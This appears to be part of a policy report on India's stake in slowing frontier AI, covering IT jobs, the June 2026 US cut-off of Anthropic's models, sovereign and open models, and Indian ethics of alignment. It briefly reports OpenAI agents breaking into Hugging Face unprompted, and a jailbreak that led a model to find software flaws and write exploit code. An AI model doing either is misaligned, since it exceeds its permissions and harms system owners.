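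The growth has largely bypassed the best-known companies. Business Standard calculated that the combined revenue of the ten largest listed firms rose by only 3.6% in dollars, to $93.3 billion. That equalled 45.8% of India's software exports, the lowest share in 20 years. The share peaked at 71.9% in 2017–18, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. A likelier cause than AI is that multinational companies have opened their own technology centres in India and moved work there that they used to give to Indian firms.

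The survey complicates the CNA analysts' argument because exporters delivered 91.7% of these services remotely, mostly to the United States (54.1%) and Europe (31.8%). Managers in New York and London therefore largely decide whether an AI model replaces a software tester in Hyderabad. The pace of AI adoption in India would have little effect on that job, which depends on how quickly foreign clients take up AI and how good frontier models become at programming. Frontier AI is already an immediate concern for the industry that earns a quarter of India's export income.

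### Jobs at the large firms

So far the large firms have not shed many workers. The five biggest (TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) had 16,055 more employees in September 2026 than in March, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). That is an increase of less than 2%. *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) reported experts' caution that the increase did not necessarily mean steady demand had returned.

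The companies differ a good deal. TCS, the largest, gained more than 4,200 people in the September quarter and ended it with 598,056 (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026). It hired 10,000 new graduates that quarter, so much of the recruitment replaced people who had left. Infosys gained 4,480 in the same three months but only 551 over the whole year, on a workforce of 332,542 (EconoTimes, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*, 2026). HCLTech lost 3,292 people between April and June, its steepest fall in at least five quarters, while its profit rose (webindia123, *HCLTech's workforce declines by 3,292 in the April-June quarter*, 2026). In the following quarter it grew faster than TCS, Infosys or Wipro. A single quarter is weak evidence, but revenue in this business used to grow when a company hired more people.

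Figures from the staffing company Xpheno are gloomier, showing a 3% fall in headcount at the major firms in 2026, according to an October 2026 story in the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi. Xpheno looked at IT and engineering staff, which may explain part of the difference. The companies' own totals are the safer guide to total employment, but they would not show a shift from engineers to other staff.

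The pressure is easier to see in prices, because a client that knows its supplier can now do a job with six people instead of ten will ask for a share of the saving. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) listed this pressure among the causes of weak demand, along with economic uncertainty and international tension. The companies have so far protected their profits by using AI to cut their own costs. Dhruvaraj's *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026) reported that TCS kept its operating margin at 24% and Infosys at 21% in the September quarter. New work has also helped. TCS put its AI revenue at $3.1 billion a year in EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), though each company defines AI revenue in its own way. TCS's total revenue still rose by just 0.5%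 over the previous quarter.

*India Is Asking the Wrong Question About AI*, an essay on the Indian business site Founding Fuel, predicted that AI would "reprice" the industry without destroying it, and all this fits that prediction. The essay predicted that cheaper software would eventually raise demand, because companies abandon many projects over cost, but that there would be more layoffs in the meantime. It compared the industry's likely future to that of airlines, which still carry plenty of passengers but struggle to make money. So far, the industry's margins have held up better than that comparison suggests.

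It also offers an early test of NITI Aayog's assumption that displaced workers will find equally productive jobs in the same sector. Exports are growing and the multinationals' centres are hiring, so many people who would once have joined TCS can find work elsewhere. However, the large firms are adding very few jobs in total. Graduates who are never hired are the most likely to lose out, and layoff counts do not include them.

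### India as an "AI loser"

Investors were pessimistic about India's position well before the September calls. During the AI boom they bought shares in Asian companies that make chips and other hardware. India has few of those, and its best-known technology companies sell labour that AI can partly replace. Raychaudhuri (2026) argued in *Is India Asia's ultimate 'anti-AI' trade?* that by August the boom was cooling and India had unexpectedly become a haven for investors.

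A haven here is a place to put money when AI shares fall. Indian shares can serve as one because they gained so little from the boom, but this does not mean that Indian programmers are safe. The trade implies that some investors expect India to do relatively well when enthusiasm for AI fades, which raises the question of whether a deliberate slowdown would also help India.

### Why existing models would keep spreading

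If nobody trained a stronger model for two years, Indian companies and their clients would still have today's models. Nobody could recall the ones that thousands of people have already downloaded. Hindustan Times' *Today’s AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026) pointed out that training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, but that a company does not have to repeat the training each time someone uses the model. The article predicted that AI would become cheap enough for customers to own and run themselves.

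Most organisations are also far from using all that current models can do. A bank that needs several years to connect AI to its core systems would spend a two-year pause catching up. Outsourcing contracts often run for years, and clients may not demand lower prices until renewal, so existing models would keep pushing prices down in 2027 and 2028. Meanwhile, developers would keep improving the software around the models and adapting the models to particular jobs. According to Founding Fuel, even ten years of aggressive adoption would not close India's productivity gaps.

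For this reason, a slowdown is a poor way to save the jobs that current models can already do. It would protect work they cannot yet do reliably, such as designing large systems or managing a whole project, which is the work Indian firms hope to move their staff into. How fast frontier models improve determines how long new skills stay useful. A programmer who spends a year learning to supervise AI-written code will have wasted much of that year if the next model needs little supervision.

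Founding Fuel argued that such workers had a more lasting protection, because a model cannot bear legal responsibility and someone must answer for what it does. That is true of lawyers and doctors, and probably of the engineers who maintain a bank's payment system. But one engineer can sign off the work that ten used to do, so the need for a responsible person keeps some people employed but does not determine how many.

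### What the extra time would be worth

The value of a slowdown to workers depends on its length. Indian engineering students spend four years on their degrees, so the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposed in November would make little difference to what they should study. The extra one or two years he hoped for in September would matter more. Colleges could revise their courses, and the paid training the Economic Survey recommended would have time to produce some graduates. But the slowdown would only postpone the problem if India did not use it to set up these programmes.

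For comparison, the cost of slower progress can be estimated from NITI Aayog's own figures. If a slowdown halted all new AI adoption in India for a full year, the economy would grow by 5.7% that year instead of about 6.4%. If growth then returned to the higher rate, GDP in 2035 would be about $50 billion, or 0.7%, smaller. This is a pessimistic estimate, because firms would carry on adopting existing models and lose much less. Amodei's waiting period would cost them almost nothing directly, because AI companies could sell a new model while they waited to use it in research.

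This sum could be too low. NITI Aayog's team chose its adoption rates in 2025, and later models may prove far more useful than it expected. Cheap tools also depend on expensive ones, because developers often make a small model by training it on a large one's answers, a method called distillation. The Founding Fuel article treated frontier models chiefly as raw material for such systems. If the large models arrived later, a clinic in rural Bihar would also wait longer for a cheap assistant that could examine symptoms reliably in Maithili. The calculation also puts no value on AI-led medical research, where a year's delay could lead to more deaths.

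The gains and losses would also fall on different people. A slower frontier would most help software engineers, who are relatively well paid. Patients, farmers and small traders would bear more of the harm from late tools, though each of them would probably lose little from a delay of a few months. These figures suggest that a short slowdown would do India little harm, even before counting any reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and would benefit workers only modestly.

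### Mittal's argument about investment

Sunil Bharti Mittal, the chairman of Bharti Enterprises, suggested another benefit in an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV on 13 November. He said India would have room to attract more computing and data-centre projects if American investment in AI cooled, according to EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026). Mittal's group runs data centres, so he would gain from such a shift. He compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, which ended in a crash although the internet survived. The comparison has some appeal in India, whose software exporters later made good use of the undersea cables that telecom companies overbuilt in those years.

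Investment is growing. India had about 1,575 megawatts of data-centre capacity, up from 375 in 2020. The rating agency Crisil expects the capacity that operators rent out to other companies to grow fivefold, to about 7.5 gigawatts, by March 2030, at a cost of more than 3 trillion rupees. Customers have signed up for over 95% of the capacity under construction. But this growth began while American spending was booming, and EconoTimes noted that the figures show no shift of investment from the United States to India.

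The effect could easily be the opposite. American technology companies are among the largest customers for data centres everywhere, and a company that cuts its budget may cancel a project in Mumbai before one in Virginia. Other countries would also compete for any money that moved. The Japanese investor SoftBank has committed to 5 gigawatts in France alone, two-thirds of what Crisil projects for India's whole rental market. Crisil also named power supply, grid connections and official approvals as limits on Indian construction, and cheaper capital would not remove those.

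Mittal was talking about spending, which can fall without frontier development slowing. Investors might lose patience with AI companies while researchers kept finding cheaper ways to train stronger models. A pacing agreement could also leave spending high, since companies need data centres to run their existing models, and need more as they gain customers. India might even benefit, because a company barred from training its next model for a few months could use the time to sell its current one in Indian languages. The data centres would bring construction work and tax revenue, but they need few staff once they open, so they would do little for programmers who had lost their jobs.

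## The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models

A country that puts AI adoption first, as the CNA analysts advised, needs reliable access to the models it adopts. In June 2026, India lost access to Anthropic's strongest public model for more than two weeks, starting three days after its release. The US government made the decision, which was not aimed at India in particular.

### What the directive ordered

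Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Export controls are legal limits on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, and they can apply even to those in the United States. The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everybody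 but kept its other models running.

Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, but other laboratories could check this claim. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reported that more than 100 security researchers had also complained that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

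The cut-off probably did little practical damage in India, because few firms could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. An order against an established model would do far more harm. For example, the software company TCS has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and public bodies.

Anthropic serves Indian customers from cloud capacity it rents from Amazon in India, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) in *Explained*. But running the models in India would not have prevented the cut-off, because the directive applied based on users' nationality, wherever the computers were.

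### The assurance at the Pax Silica summit

India raised the matter in Washington on 25 June, at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build AI supply chains that do not depend on China. These supply chains include minerals, chips, energy, data centres and AI models. Seven countries signed the initiative's founding declaration in December 2025, according to the Asia Society (2026). India joined on 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi AI summit, and signed a separate statement with the United States on AI partnership. By June the group had 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, as Bean noted in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

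The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once, although the initiative's name suggests silicon chips. Carnegie's researchers also saw the initiative as a way to promote American technology abroad. Critics complain that it is non-binding. India had been a member for almost four months when the directive arrived, but membership did not exempt it.

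Krishnan of the IT ministry, who led the Indian delegation, told two news organisations how the Americans had replied. He told the South China Morning Post that US officials had said that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). He told ANI that the Americans would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue" (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). In both interviews he was relaying what officials had told him, and he mentioned no written commitment.

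Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary responsible for economic affairs, did not repeat the promise that Krishnan had reported. In ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), he called the talks too sensitive to discuss in public and promised a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models.

Even if Krishnan's account was exact, the assurance was narrow. It covered a model only "once it is provided", so Washington could still withhold a new one from the start. Washington could also decide who counted as "trusted partners". Fable 5 was still switched off in India when Krishnan spoke.

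### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the US government on how it releases future models, and to report malicious use. Sobhan (2026) listed these terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic also promised American officials early access to its most capable models, along with computing power to test them. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests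 more often. The stricter filter also applied to Indian programmers, although no Indian official had taken part in the settlement.

In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. He wrote it five days after Krishnan reported that the United States would not cut off access. The letter is much better evidence of where India stands than Krishnan's report, because it set out the conditions on which a named official lifted the ban.

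A second ban could also last longer. American customers lost Fable 5 in June because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, so American companies also had reason to want the ban lifted. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider checks on users' nationality. Once companies have such checks, Washington could cut off only foreigners, and fewer Americans would object.

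### The British testers in September

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute is a government body that tests frontier models. News reports in late September said that Trump had told the companies to withhold the models. A British official confirmed the temporary request, and Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

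American officials said they wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. One told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But British testers had access to Fable 5 to work on its safeguards in the weeks before its June release, so they had lost some of that access by September.

The administration then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American companies could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

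Washington put American organisations first in both episodes, but each ended within about three weeks, so neither supports the fear that it intends to deny its partners frontier AI permanently. Even a short delay can matter a great deal with a model that finds software flaws, because an Indian bank has to wait while its American competitors use the model to repair their systems. If attackers get a similar model from another developer in the meantime, the bank is more exposed. Britain had a long working relationship with both companies and one of the world's best-funded testing bodies. India has less to offer as a tester and could expect to wait at least as long as Britain did.

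### Why June matters to the argument over a slowdown

A pacing agreement might require licences for the strongest models, official reviews before release, or limits on who may use them. By the end of June the United States had used or set up a version of each. The Commerce Department had required a licence for Fable 5. An executive order had created a voluntary scheme under which companies offer new models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Most frontier companies outside China are American, so officials in Washington would probably run many of the controls under any agreement. After the June cut-off, Indians have good reason to ask what else those officials might use the controls for.

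A slowdown limits what companies build next, whereas the June directive limited who could use a model that already existed. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would not stop a company from selling its new model in India. New Delhi could therefore support limits on development while opposing limits on access. In practice, though, the two would be hard to separate. If a review found a new model dangerous, officials would want to restrict who could use it, and in June they restricted foreigners first.

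Still, Washington cut off Fable 5 without any pacing agreement. It used export control powers that it will keep whether or not India supports a slowdown, so the failure of the negotiations would not protect India. Clear rules might even help. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An agreement that India helped write could set out what evidence justifies a cut-off and how a foreign government can challenge one.

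In Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026), published three days after Amodei's first essay, Nitin Desai, an economist and former senior UN official, called first for India to promote and join a negotiated global consensus on keeping AI under control. He also wanted India to develop its own models and stop depending on computing power outside its borders, so that it would not become "a loser dependent on others". Desai was right to ask for both, because the more easily India can manage without a particular American model, the less it has to fear from an agreement that might delay that model.

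### Building Indian models

The most ambitious way to reduce dependence is to build sovereign models, which Indian organisations control themselves. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam had already argued for this on 20 February, the day India joined Pax Silica. He said that without its own foundational AI, India would become "a digital colony" that depended on other countries for a core technology, according to The Tribune's *India must develop sovereign AI to avoid 'digital colony' risk* (2026).

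The colonial comparison covers two dangers. Raghavan's November complaint about exporting data was about who earns the money, while the June cut-off was about who can switch the service off. Better payment for Indian data would address only the first danger. Raghavan also said India must understand AI at a fundamental level, which applies to both. Engineers who have trained a model from scratch are better able to adapt, test or quickly replace someone else's. That is a good reason to support Sarvam even while its models are far behind the frontier.

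An Indian model protects its users from a foreign order cutting off access. It can keep a tax helpline or a farming adviser running in Indian languages, but it cannot currently replace Fable 5 for difficult programming. Desai added the commercial test of whether Indians would choose a sovereign model over American and Chinese ones. The model offers very little protection if they do not.

The cost of sovereign AI depends on the aim. Within two days of the directive, Indian commentators were discussing a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Each year's funding would be nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. According to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI*, Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the Indian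 software company Zoho, thought this was far too little to compete at the frontier, which he estimated would cost more than $100 billion. He said he would not ask the government for tens of billions because the money had better uses.

Vembu's figure is much too high for a single training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million GPU hours on the assumptions used earlier for Indian chips, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. His figure is more plausible as the cost of staying at the frontier for years, including data centres, researchers, failed experiments and serving millions of users. The proposed fund could probably pay for a capable model some way behind the leaders, but not for keeping up with them permanently.

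Vembu also pointed out that India could not buy all the GPUs it would need, even with enough money, because the United States restricts them too. Every plan for Indian models has this weakness, but a chip cut-off would take effect more slowly than a model cut-off. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving a letter. If the United States stopped chip sales to India, the chips already in Indian data centres would keep working for years. India would fall behind gradually as they aged, which would give it time to negotiate or find another supplier.

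Who owns the chips therefore matters as well as where they are. Desai's rule against computing power from outside India would let a bank rely on an American cloud company's data centre in Mumbai, but the US government could order that company to stop serving the bank. Chips that an Indian company owns are safer, even if they came from the same American factory order.

### Using open-weight models

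Vembu wanted the government to ensure that Indian organisations immediately adopted smaller open-weight models, both Indian and Chinese. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

This gives strong protection against a repeat of June, because nobody can switch off a copy that an Indian hospital already has. Aishwarya Lakshmi T reported that during the shutdown the startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But only users who run the model themselves get the full protection, because those who use it through DeepSeek's own service can still lose it overnight.

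The model is cheap or free, but the user has to pay for chips and engineers and keep it secure. The best open models also lag behind the best closed ones by some months. When Desai asked a Chinese model about Tiananmen in 1989, it refused to answer. He also cited a test in which another Chinese model gave balanced answers in English and pro-Chinese ones in Chinese. Such behavior would matter in a school, though hardly in a program that reads invoices.

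Chips are a smaller problem here because someone else has already done the training. The larger uncertainty is whether developers will keep publishing strong models. If the United States and China agreed to limit the pace of development, they might well restrict open releases near the frontier, because regulators lose control of a model once people have downloaded it. India would then lose future versions of its best protection against American controls, a risk it has not publicly addressed in its response to the slowdown calls.

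Washington created Pax Silica to keep China out of AI supply chains, so India might also find it harder to remain a "trusted partner" if its banks ran on Chinese models.

### Buying from several suppliers

A company that can switch between suppliers protects itself in case one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or quarrels with its government. Anthropic has already had such a quarrel. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute over surveillance and weapons, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

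Being ready to switch models costs money even if the customer never switches. A bank has to test both models on its own tasks, adapt its software to them, and satisfy its regulator that the substitute is safe. A startup like Lindy can switch in days, but a bank that has signed a second contract without trying the second model may take months.

Using several suppliers also protects a firm less than it appears to if all of them are American. In late June, an Indian firm that had lost access to Fable 5 could not simply switch to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, which was open only to vetted partners. Both restrictions came from the US government. A better arrangement would pair an American model with an open one that the firm had already tested on Indian-owned chips. The open model might be less capable, but most banking tasks do not need a frontier model. Using several suppliers does not reduce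 dependence on imported chips unless the suppliers also use different kinds of hardware.

### Negotiating a written guarantee

India could also try to turn Krishnan's spoken assurance into a written agreement. Of these responses, only this one would protect access to frontier AI itself, and it could cover chips as well as models.

An American promise never to cut off access would give India little protection, because the United States would insist on an exception for emergencies and would have called the June cut-off an emergency. India might do better to ask for narrower commitments. The United States could promise to give its reasons to an Indian official in confidence, to review any ban within a fixed number of days, and to leave older models running. The June directive covered only two models and older ones kept running, so Indian users suffered little. Indian defenders of banks and power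 grids could also ask to receive models such as Mythos at the same time as their American counterparts.

The US government would want something in return for guaranteeing India access to American models. Judging by its settlement with Anthropic, it would probably ask India to report misuse and protect the models against theft, and it might ask India to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems. Excluding Chinese models could make India more dependent on American ones, so India would have to weigh guaranteed access against its freedom to use alternatives.

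## The Outlook India column: Indian ethics and the control of powerful AI

Most of the Indian argument over a slowdown was about national interests such as exports, chips and access to American models. Ranjan (2026) treated it as a question of ethics in *The Last Face In The Queue*, a column published in Outlook India on 3 October. He described alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) as the oldest problem in civilisation, how to "teach conduct to a power greater than yourself". He argued that India had older words for this problem and that the world now needed them.

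The column opened with Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Ranjan then claimed that India had been "field-testing" its own answer for more than two thousand years, and gave four examples: the emperor Ashoka's rock edicts, Gandhi's "talisman", the Indian Constitution, and a *sarna* (a grove sacred to indigenous communities in the eastern state of Jharkhand).

Manish Ranjan is a senior civil servant in Jharkhand who has written eight books on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Jharkhand IAS officer pens eight-book series on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He had sounded more hopeful a few weeks earlier in *The notebook that started eight books* (Ranjan, 2026), where he wrote that AI could give a village child a patient tutor, a farmer an agronomist in his pocket, and a mother far from any specialist an explanation of her child's symptoms at midnight. He thought people were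 more likely to hand over their own judgement "one convenient click at a time" than to face a revolt by machines.

The two columns are hard to reconcile. In September Ranjan wrote that technology "has no conscience of its own. It inherits ours." If that were reliably true, alignment would be simple, because a well-meaning developer would get a well-meaning model. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at the company asking them to. The October column, which treats AI as a power that people still have to teach, is closer to the problem that alignment researchers describe.

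### What Ashoka's edicts ask of a ruler

Ashoka's army conquered Kalinga, roughly the modern state of Odisha, in about 262 BC. In an edict about the war, he wrote that 100,000 people were killed, 150,000 were deported and many more died from other causes. He expressed deep remorse and asked his descendants not to consider new conquests. His edicts survive in more than thirty places in India, Nepal, Pakistan and Afghanistan, according to Dhammika's introduction to *The Edicts of King Asoka*, an English version.

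Ashoka ordered officials to bring him reports on the people's affairs at any hour, even if he was eating or in his bedchamber. He described this work as repaying a debt to all beings. Dhammika warns that many passages are unclear and that translations differ widely, but another translation, *Inscriptions Of Asoka*, also refers to a debt to "all living beings". Ashoka also supplied medicinal herbs to his own subjects and to people beyond his borders.

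He backed his good intentions with checks on his judges. He told the judges of one city in Kalinga that people were being jailed and even killed without cause, and that he would send inspectors every five years to see whether the judges were following his instructions. He gave prisoners under sentence of death three days before execution so that their relatives could appeal.

That stay of execution is the edicts' closest parallel to the slowdown debate. Nobody can reverse an execution, so a short delay gives someone a chance to find a mistake first. Supporters of a slowdown make a similar argument about releasing or building on a model whose dangers nobody understands. But three days helped a prisoner only if he had relatives to appeal for him, and Ashoka suggested that the others spend the time fasting or giving gifts. A waiting period for AI would be equally pointless if nobody tested the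 model during it.

Ashoka is also a poor example for Ranjan because Ranjan asked how people can teach conduct to a power greater than themselves, and Ashoka was the greater power. He restrained himself only after he had won, and he kept Kalinga. He also reminded the forest peoples of his empire that he could still punish them, in the same edict that expresses his remorse, which makes him an awkward example to pair with a sacred grove in Jharkhand. The edicts are more useful as advice to the heads of AI companies and governments than as a guide to controlling an AI system. They also show how fragile voluntary restraint is, since Ashoka could only ask his great-grandsons to continue it.

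The Constitution is a better example because it does not depend on a ruler's remorse. If the government violates an Indian citizen's fundamental rights, the citizen can go to the Supreme Court, whatever ministers think of the case.

"Field-testing" is also too strong a word for Ashoka's reforms. He reported that persuasion had done much more than regulation to stop people harming animals, but he was judging his own policy. Dhammika, who admires him, concedes that nobody can know how well the reforms worked or how long they lasted.

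### Gandhi's talisman

The talisman is a short note that Gandhi wrote near the end of his life. ServiceSpace's *My Life is My Message* dates it to 8 August 1947, a week before India's independence, while *Gandhi's Talisman*, a page on a website about his life, describes it as one of the last notes he left in 1948. According to *The Gandhi Talisman*, he sent it in a letter to a friend who was tormented by doubts, the letter went missing, and someone later wrote out the words from memory. The wording varies slightly between versions, but the instructions are the same:

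1. Recall the face of the poorest and weakest person you have ever seen.
2. Ask whether the step you are considering will be of any use to that person.
3. Ask whether it will restore the person's control over "his own life and destiny". Gandhi's word for this was *swaraj*, or self-rule.

Gandhi promised that the reader's doubts would then melt away. He meant the test for times of doubt, or when "the self becomes too much with you", so it is partly a remedy for self-interest, which is common among both executives and politicians in the slowdown debate. Thinking of a hungry person may well clear up doubts about one's own motives, but it can't settle whether the next model will attack a bank.

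### Upadhyaya and the last person

The queue in Ranjan's title recalls Deendayal Upadhyaya, whom Outlook India lists with Gandhi among the column's subjects. Upadhyaya led the Bharatiya Jana Sangh, the forerunner of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and died in 1968. According to the India Foundation, his term *antyodaya* means the rise of the last person in the queue. Under this idea, a country should measure its economic progress by the people at the bottom of society, and guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living and every able-bodied person a job.

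In *Integral Humanism*, lectures he gave in Bombay in April 1965, Upadhyaya called the machine the worker's assistant and blamed the economic system when machines competed with workers. Western engineers had designed their machines for countries short of workers, so he thought India would be making "a serious mistake" by importing them. He argued that an idle machine ties up only the money already spent on it, while an unemployed person still has to eat every day. He accepted that machines would replace the hand spinning wheel, which Gandhi had made a symbol of self-reliance, but he did not want automatic machines everywhere. He put full employment first, and *Integral Humanism* gives the rule as "Everyone who eats must get work".

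By this standard, an AI tool that lets a village health worker see more patients is good for India, but one that replaces a call-centre clerk is bad unless the clerk finds other work. NITI Aayog assumed that displaced workers would find other jobs, while Upadhyaya would have wanted the jobs secured first.

Upadhyaya's rule can conflict with Gandhi's. If an automated helpline gives a poor farmer free advice but puts a clerk in Ranchi out of work, Gandhi's talisman favours the farmer because it gives priority to the poorest. Upadhyaya wanted to protect both, but did not explain what a government should do when it can't.

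The government still uses Upadhyaya's language. New India Samachar's *Pioneer of Antyodaya* (2026), a page in an official magazine, describes the smile on the last person's face as the measure of India's progress. CASI, a centre for research on India at the University of Pennsylvania, has published the more critical view that the BJP has shaped Upadhyaya's memory to its liking without much substance. His lectures do have substance, but a minister can praise the last person without accepting anything else in them.

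### Applying the talisman to a one-year slowdown

The following example is this report's, not Ranjan's. Suppose that for twelve months no company may train a model stronger than today's, while everyone keeps using the existing ones. The face to recall is that of a woman in rural Jharkhand who farms a small plot, has no savings and lives a long bus ride from a doctor.

She has a strong reason to want the delay. If an AI agent attacks a bank and payments stop for two weeks, a family in Mumbai can live on its savings, while she has to borrow at high interest or buy less food. She probably has no insurance or lawyer either. But she also has a strong reason to want speed, because a better model might recognise a dangerous fever in her child or warn her about a crop disease in time to save the harvest. The family in Mumbai loses less by waiting because it already has a paediatrician.

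The table illustrates the disagreement, and all its figures are invented. Suppose that the stronger model would lower her risk of dying by 1 in 2,000 for each year she has it, and that a one-year slowdown would remove a tenth of her risk of being killed in a catastrophe caused by frontier AI.

| | If the risk of catastrophe is high | If it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that a catastrophe kills her, without a slowdown | 5% | 0.1% |
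| Reduction in that risk from a one-year slowdown | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Added risk from a year without the better model | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Safer choice for her | Delay | Speed |

Two people who both put her first can still disagree about the slowdown because they estimate the risk differently. On these assumptions, delay becomes the safer choice once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 0.5%.

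The benefit assumed for the better model is high, which favours speed. India has between six and seven deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so a benefit of 1 in 2,000 would mean that one year's progress in AI prevented about one death in 13. The benefit also depends on the model reaching her. If she has no phone signal, or her clinic has no nurse to act on the advice, she may see only a tenth of it. Delay would then be safer at any risk above 0.05%, which includes the low figure in the table. People who oppose a slowdown on behalf of the poor therefore need to show that new models reach poor people quickly, and so far adoption in India has been slow.

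The sum counts only deaths. Counting better harvests would strengthen the case for speed, while counting stopped payments and lost wages would strengthen the case for delay. The sum also leaves out Gandhi's question about control. An AI adviser on the farmer's phone might raise her yields and still leave her with less say over her own farm, if she can't question its advice or if a foreign government can switch it off. A slowdown would do nothing about either problem. An adviser that explains its reasons in her language, and a person she can call when it is wrong, would help whether frontier models improve quickly or slowly.

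### "Ahimsa against extinction"

Ajay Kumar applied another of Gandhi's principles, *ahimsa* (non-violence), to AI two days before Ranjan's column appeared. He argued in Business Standard on the eve of Gandhi's birthday that India could not be a bystander to superintelligence, because few acts could be more violent than the extinction of humanity.

The last-person principle adds little to an argument about extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike. It matters more for smaller disasters that wealthy people can wait out, such as a long failure of the banks or the power supply. Kumar's case for Indian involvement depended instead on a second danger, that control of superintelligence would be concentrated in the United States and China. He argued that everyone would live with the consequences of those two countries' decisions, so other countries needed a voice in them. A reader who thinks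 extinction very unlikely could still accept this argument.

Kumar also proposed rules for applying his principle. He thought the EU's AI Act dealt mainly with how and where people use a system, though he noted its extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. A customer-service program might start as a low-risk product and later become able to find and correct an organisation's errors on its own. He therefore wanted India to set capability thresholds, with stricter testing and oversight at each one. Laboratories already follow a similar approach, handling more dangerous germs under tighter containment. Business Standard's columnist also wanted the IndiaAI Mission to pay for the necessary skills, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and research into how models work internally.

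These proposals are sensible, but they would do little about the danger Kumar began with. Although an Indian threshold could keep a risky model out of Indian banks, it could not stop a company in California from training the model or prevent the model from escaping during a test. Kumar recognised that capability was concentrated elsewhere, and he also called for cooperation among countries outside the American-Chinese rivalry.

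His rules also do not follow from *ahimsa* alone, since another believer in non-violence could demand that all work on superintelligence stop. Kumar's political judgements led him to thresholds instead of a ban as much as his ethics did. He thought AI's advance was unlikely to stop and that neither Washington nor Beijing would hold back alone.

### Whether principles can guide policy or training

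A critic could say that these ideas are too vague to use. Applying the talisman leads to opposite conclusions when the risk estimates change, *ahimsa* is compatible with both a ban and a testing regime, and the BJP can name a rural electrification scheme after Upadhyaya without adopting his views on machines. An engineer might add that showing a model a wise saying does not make it safe.

The engineer's objection is only partly right. Developers do use written principles in training, and Anthropic trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution. Adding the talisman to such a document might improve a model's advice to an official choosing between two welfare schemes. But the harder part of alignment is making sure a model acts on its principles when it is working alone and has found an easier way to reach its goal. Better principles would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face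 if OpenAI's agents had ignored them.

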